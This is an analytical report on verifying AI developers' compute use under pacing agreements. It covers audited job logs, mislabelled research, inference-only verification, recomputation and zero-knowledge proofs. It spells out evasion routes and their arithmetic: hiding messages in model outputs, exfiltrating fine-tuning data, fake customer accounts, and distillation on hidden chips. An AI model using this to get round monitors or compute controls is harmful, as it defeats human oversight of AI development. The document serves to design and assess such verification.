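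They admit that this definition is imprecise and has many edge cases. They think the exact line matters little as long as a company cannot make large capability gains through work labelled non-capabilities. The rule therefore depends on what the work achieves, so a company could not exempt a project by giving it to its safety team.

But when a company logs a job, it often does not know what the research will achieve. An experiment to find out why a model gives dishonest answers might produce nothing useful, or might reveal a better way to train the next model. The classifier has to predict the outcome, and the auditor has to decide whether that prediction was reasonable.

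Another of Dean and Larsen's illustrative entries, for 12,400 GPU-hours, lists an evaluation script and a set of reinforcement-learning environments. Developers can use such environments to test a finished model or to train a new one. Even if this job was only a test, the company might use the results to choose settings for its next training run. To classify the job, an auditor would have to check later entries for jobs that used its results. The company might also need to correct a report it had already published.

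The 30 published projects would help expose widespread mislabelling. In the second split, non-capabilities R&D takes 11% of the company's computing power. If six of those 11 percentage points were really capabilities work, about 16 of the 30 projects would probably be mislabelled. If only 5% of the category were mislabelled, 79% of reports would include at least one mislabelled project. Recognising that project would be harder, because the company writes the description.

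The same difficulty arises when safety researchers deliberately remove a model's refusals. An auditor could use the data and the finished model to confirm the removal, but would need the research plan, the approvals and a record of what happened to the weights to judge its purpose.

### Trade secrets and missing transcripts

The full log would be extremely valuable to a competitor because it would list the company's datasets and experiments, the size of its next model and probably the date when training started. Under Dean and Larsen's plan, the public would see only the split and the supporting material. Even a split published every two weeks could reveal when a large run began, because capabilities R&D might rise sharply at that point. Longer reporting periods would hide this better, but would also delay the discovery of a violation.

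The auditor needs much more information than the public does. It could read files on the company's premises and take away only its findings, but its staff would still remember what they had read. Rules against those staff working for the company's rivals soon afterwards might therefore matter as much as encryption. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could concentrate information and power, and they recommend limiting it to large-scale computing.

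For customers with zero data retention, an auditor has no transcripts, which are the best evidence that a log entry is genuine customer work. The company might be able to record its own research under such a customer's account and attribute the missing transcript to the retention policy. The log would still contain the API key, model, token count and GPU-hours.

An auditor can use those fields for a rough check. Processing 41 million tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 5.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by the 2ND rule. That is 4 H100-hours at 40% utilisation, or 16 hours at 10%, which is more realistic when a model generates long answers. An entry of 400 hours would need an explanation. The auditor could also compare the tokens with the customer's bill and ask the customer to confirm the purchase.

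This would not expose a company that invented a customer with plausible usage, or a customer that was helping the company. An auditor could look for real payments, but a large partner might pay the company and still be running the company's research.

### Permitting only inference

An agreement could avoid many of these judgements by banning training on monitored chips. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification to pace frontier AI development* (Lui, 2026) describes inference-only verification as checking that chips run nothing but inference on permitted models. Nobody would have to distinguish pretraining from fine-tuning or safety research from capabilities research, because any training would break the rule. Lui mentions *AI 2040*, a plan from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, which would verify inference first and training later.

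A verifier can check the work by repeating a random sample of it. The data centre records the prompt, the answer and any random numbers it used, and the verifier runs the permitted model again on a trusted machine. If the answers differ by more than small calculation errors can explain, the data centre may have used another model or hidden a message in its output.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes such recomputation to reduce the capacity for hidden messages below 0.01%, which would stop developers from secretly sending out the answers they need for reinforcement learning. If that figure is a share of all outgoing data, a site that sends a terabyte of text a day could still hide 100 megabytes in it. Sending out the 140 gigabytes of weights in a 70-billion-parameter model would then take almost four years, but a small fine-tuning dataset of ten million generated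 tokens, about 40 megabytes of text, could be sent out in a day.

The same proposal also includes wiping the chips' memory every few minutes. Training has to keep its updated weights from one step to the next, so frequent wipes would destroy the new checkpoints before anyone could finish moving them elsewhere. The proposal estimates these measures might take about a year to put in place, and developers would then need at least another year to find training methods that worked around them. The second figure is a guess made on the assumption that AI does not greatly speed up the research.

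A cryptographic proof could replace recomputation where a company does not want to share its model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that lets a company commit to one model and then prove that a particular answer came from it. FlashProve uses a zkSNARK, a compact form of zero-knowledge proof. Its main purpose is to protect users from a service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, or from an attacker who changes the answers, but the paper also suggests using such proofs to check compliance with pacing rules.

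*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. If this means additional computation, proving every answer would be far too expensive for a commercial service, but proving one in every 1,000 would add only 7% to 9.5% to the service's computation. A service that gave a million answers a day would produce 1,000 proofs a day. If 1% of its answers came from a forbidden model, the chance of a day's sample including none of them would be about 0.004%. The verifier would have to choose the sample after the service had given its answers, and the service would need to keep the prompts until then.

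These proofs would also help verifiers detect altered models, which training detectors cannot do. If a company fine-tuned a permitted model or edited its weights to stop it refusing requests, the altered model would no longer match the original commitment, so the verifier would not have to find the run that changed it.

A valid proof shows where an answer came from, but not what the data centre did with its other chips. Lui notes that inference-only verification also needs a way to account for undeclared computation. The auditor therefore still needs chip inventories, power readings and complete logs, but no longer has to judge the purpose of each job.

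The rule would also leave open some ways to train a better model. A company could have a permitted model generate millions of worked solutions, then use them as training data on hidden chips. Every proof would be valid because the answers would come from genuine inference. Standard reinforcement learning would be harder to continue this way, because the model that generates the answers keeps changing and would soon stop matching the permitted version.

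Lui warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into inference-only verification, but does not consider it useless. The alternative is training verification, which would check that training stayed within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP. In Lui's view, this is arguably technically harder, but it would allow some training to continue.

This is a substantial advantage if an agreement has to last. Under a strict ban, a company could not fine-tune a model to fix a newly discovered safety flaw, or run most experiments on safer training methods. An exception for safety work would allow this, but inspectors would again have to decide which fine-tuning jobs qualified. Inference-only rules are therefore better suited to a temporary pause than to permanent regulation of AI development.

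### Logs in the debate on pacing

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that almost every pacing plan short of switching off the chips needs audited disclosures. Even a rule that doesn't mention computing power, such as a delay on using a new model inside the company, is easy to break on chips that nobody effectively monitors. An auditor could use Dean and Larsen's log to check whether the company obeyed such a delay, by looking for the new model in the internal inference entries and following the links to any research jobs it launched.

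Safety cases are one alternative to limits on computing power. A company would have to convince outside auditors that a model was safe before releasing it, and would halt development if it could not. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that this addresses only some of the dangers, since thieves could still steal research from a company that never released a dangerous model. Westover also argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors under commercial pressure might approve weak ones. If the limit were instead on computing power used for capabilities research, auditors would not have to judge whether a model was safe, but they would still have to decide which research counts as capabilities work.

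Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for evaluators inside frontier labs in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026). Evaluators with broad enough access could help with the parts of an audit that are hardest to do from outside, such as reading a project's code, questioning its staff and noticing when a team used supposedly non-capabilities work to improve the next model. They would also see many of the company's secrets, so their discretion would matter as well as their independence.

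Amodei calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. The two positions require different kinds of evidence. Evaluators and audited logs might satisfy a government that regulates companies on its own territory. A rival state would have little reason to trust evaluators chosen by that government, and would want to check the chips itself.

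The technical tools for verifying training workloads are not ready. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a summary by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification would let the data centres run again while the treaty remained in force.
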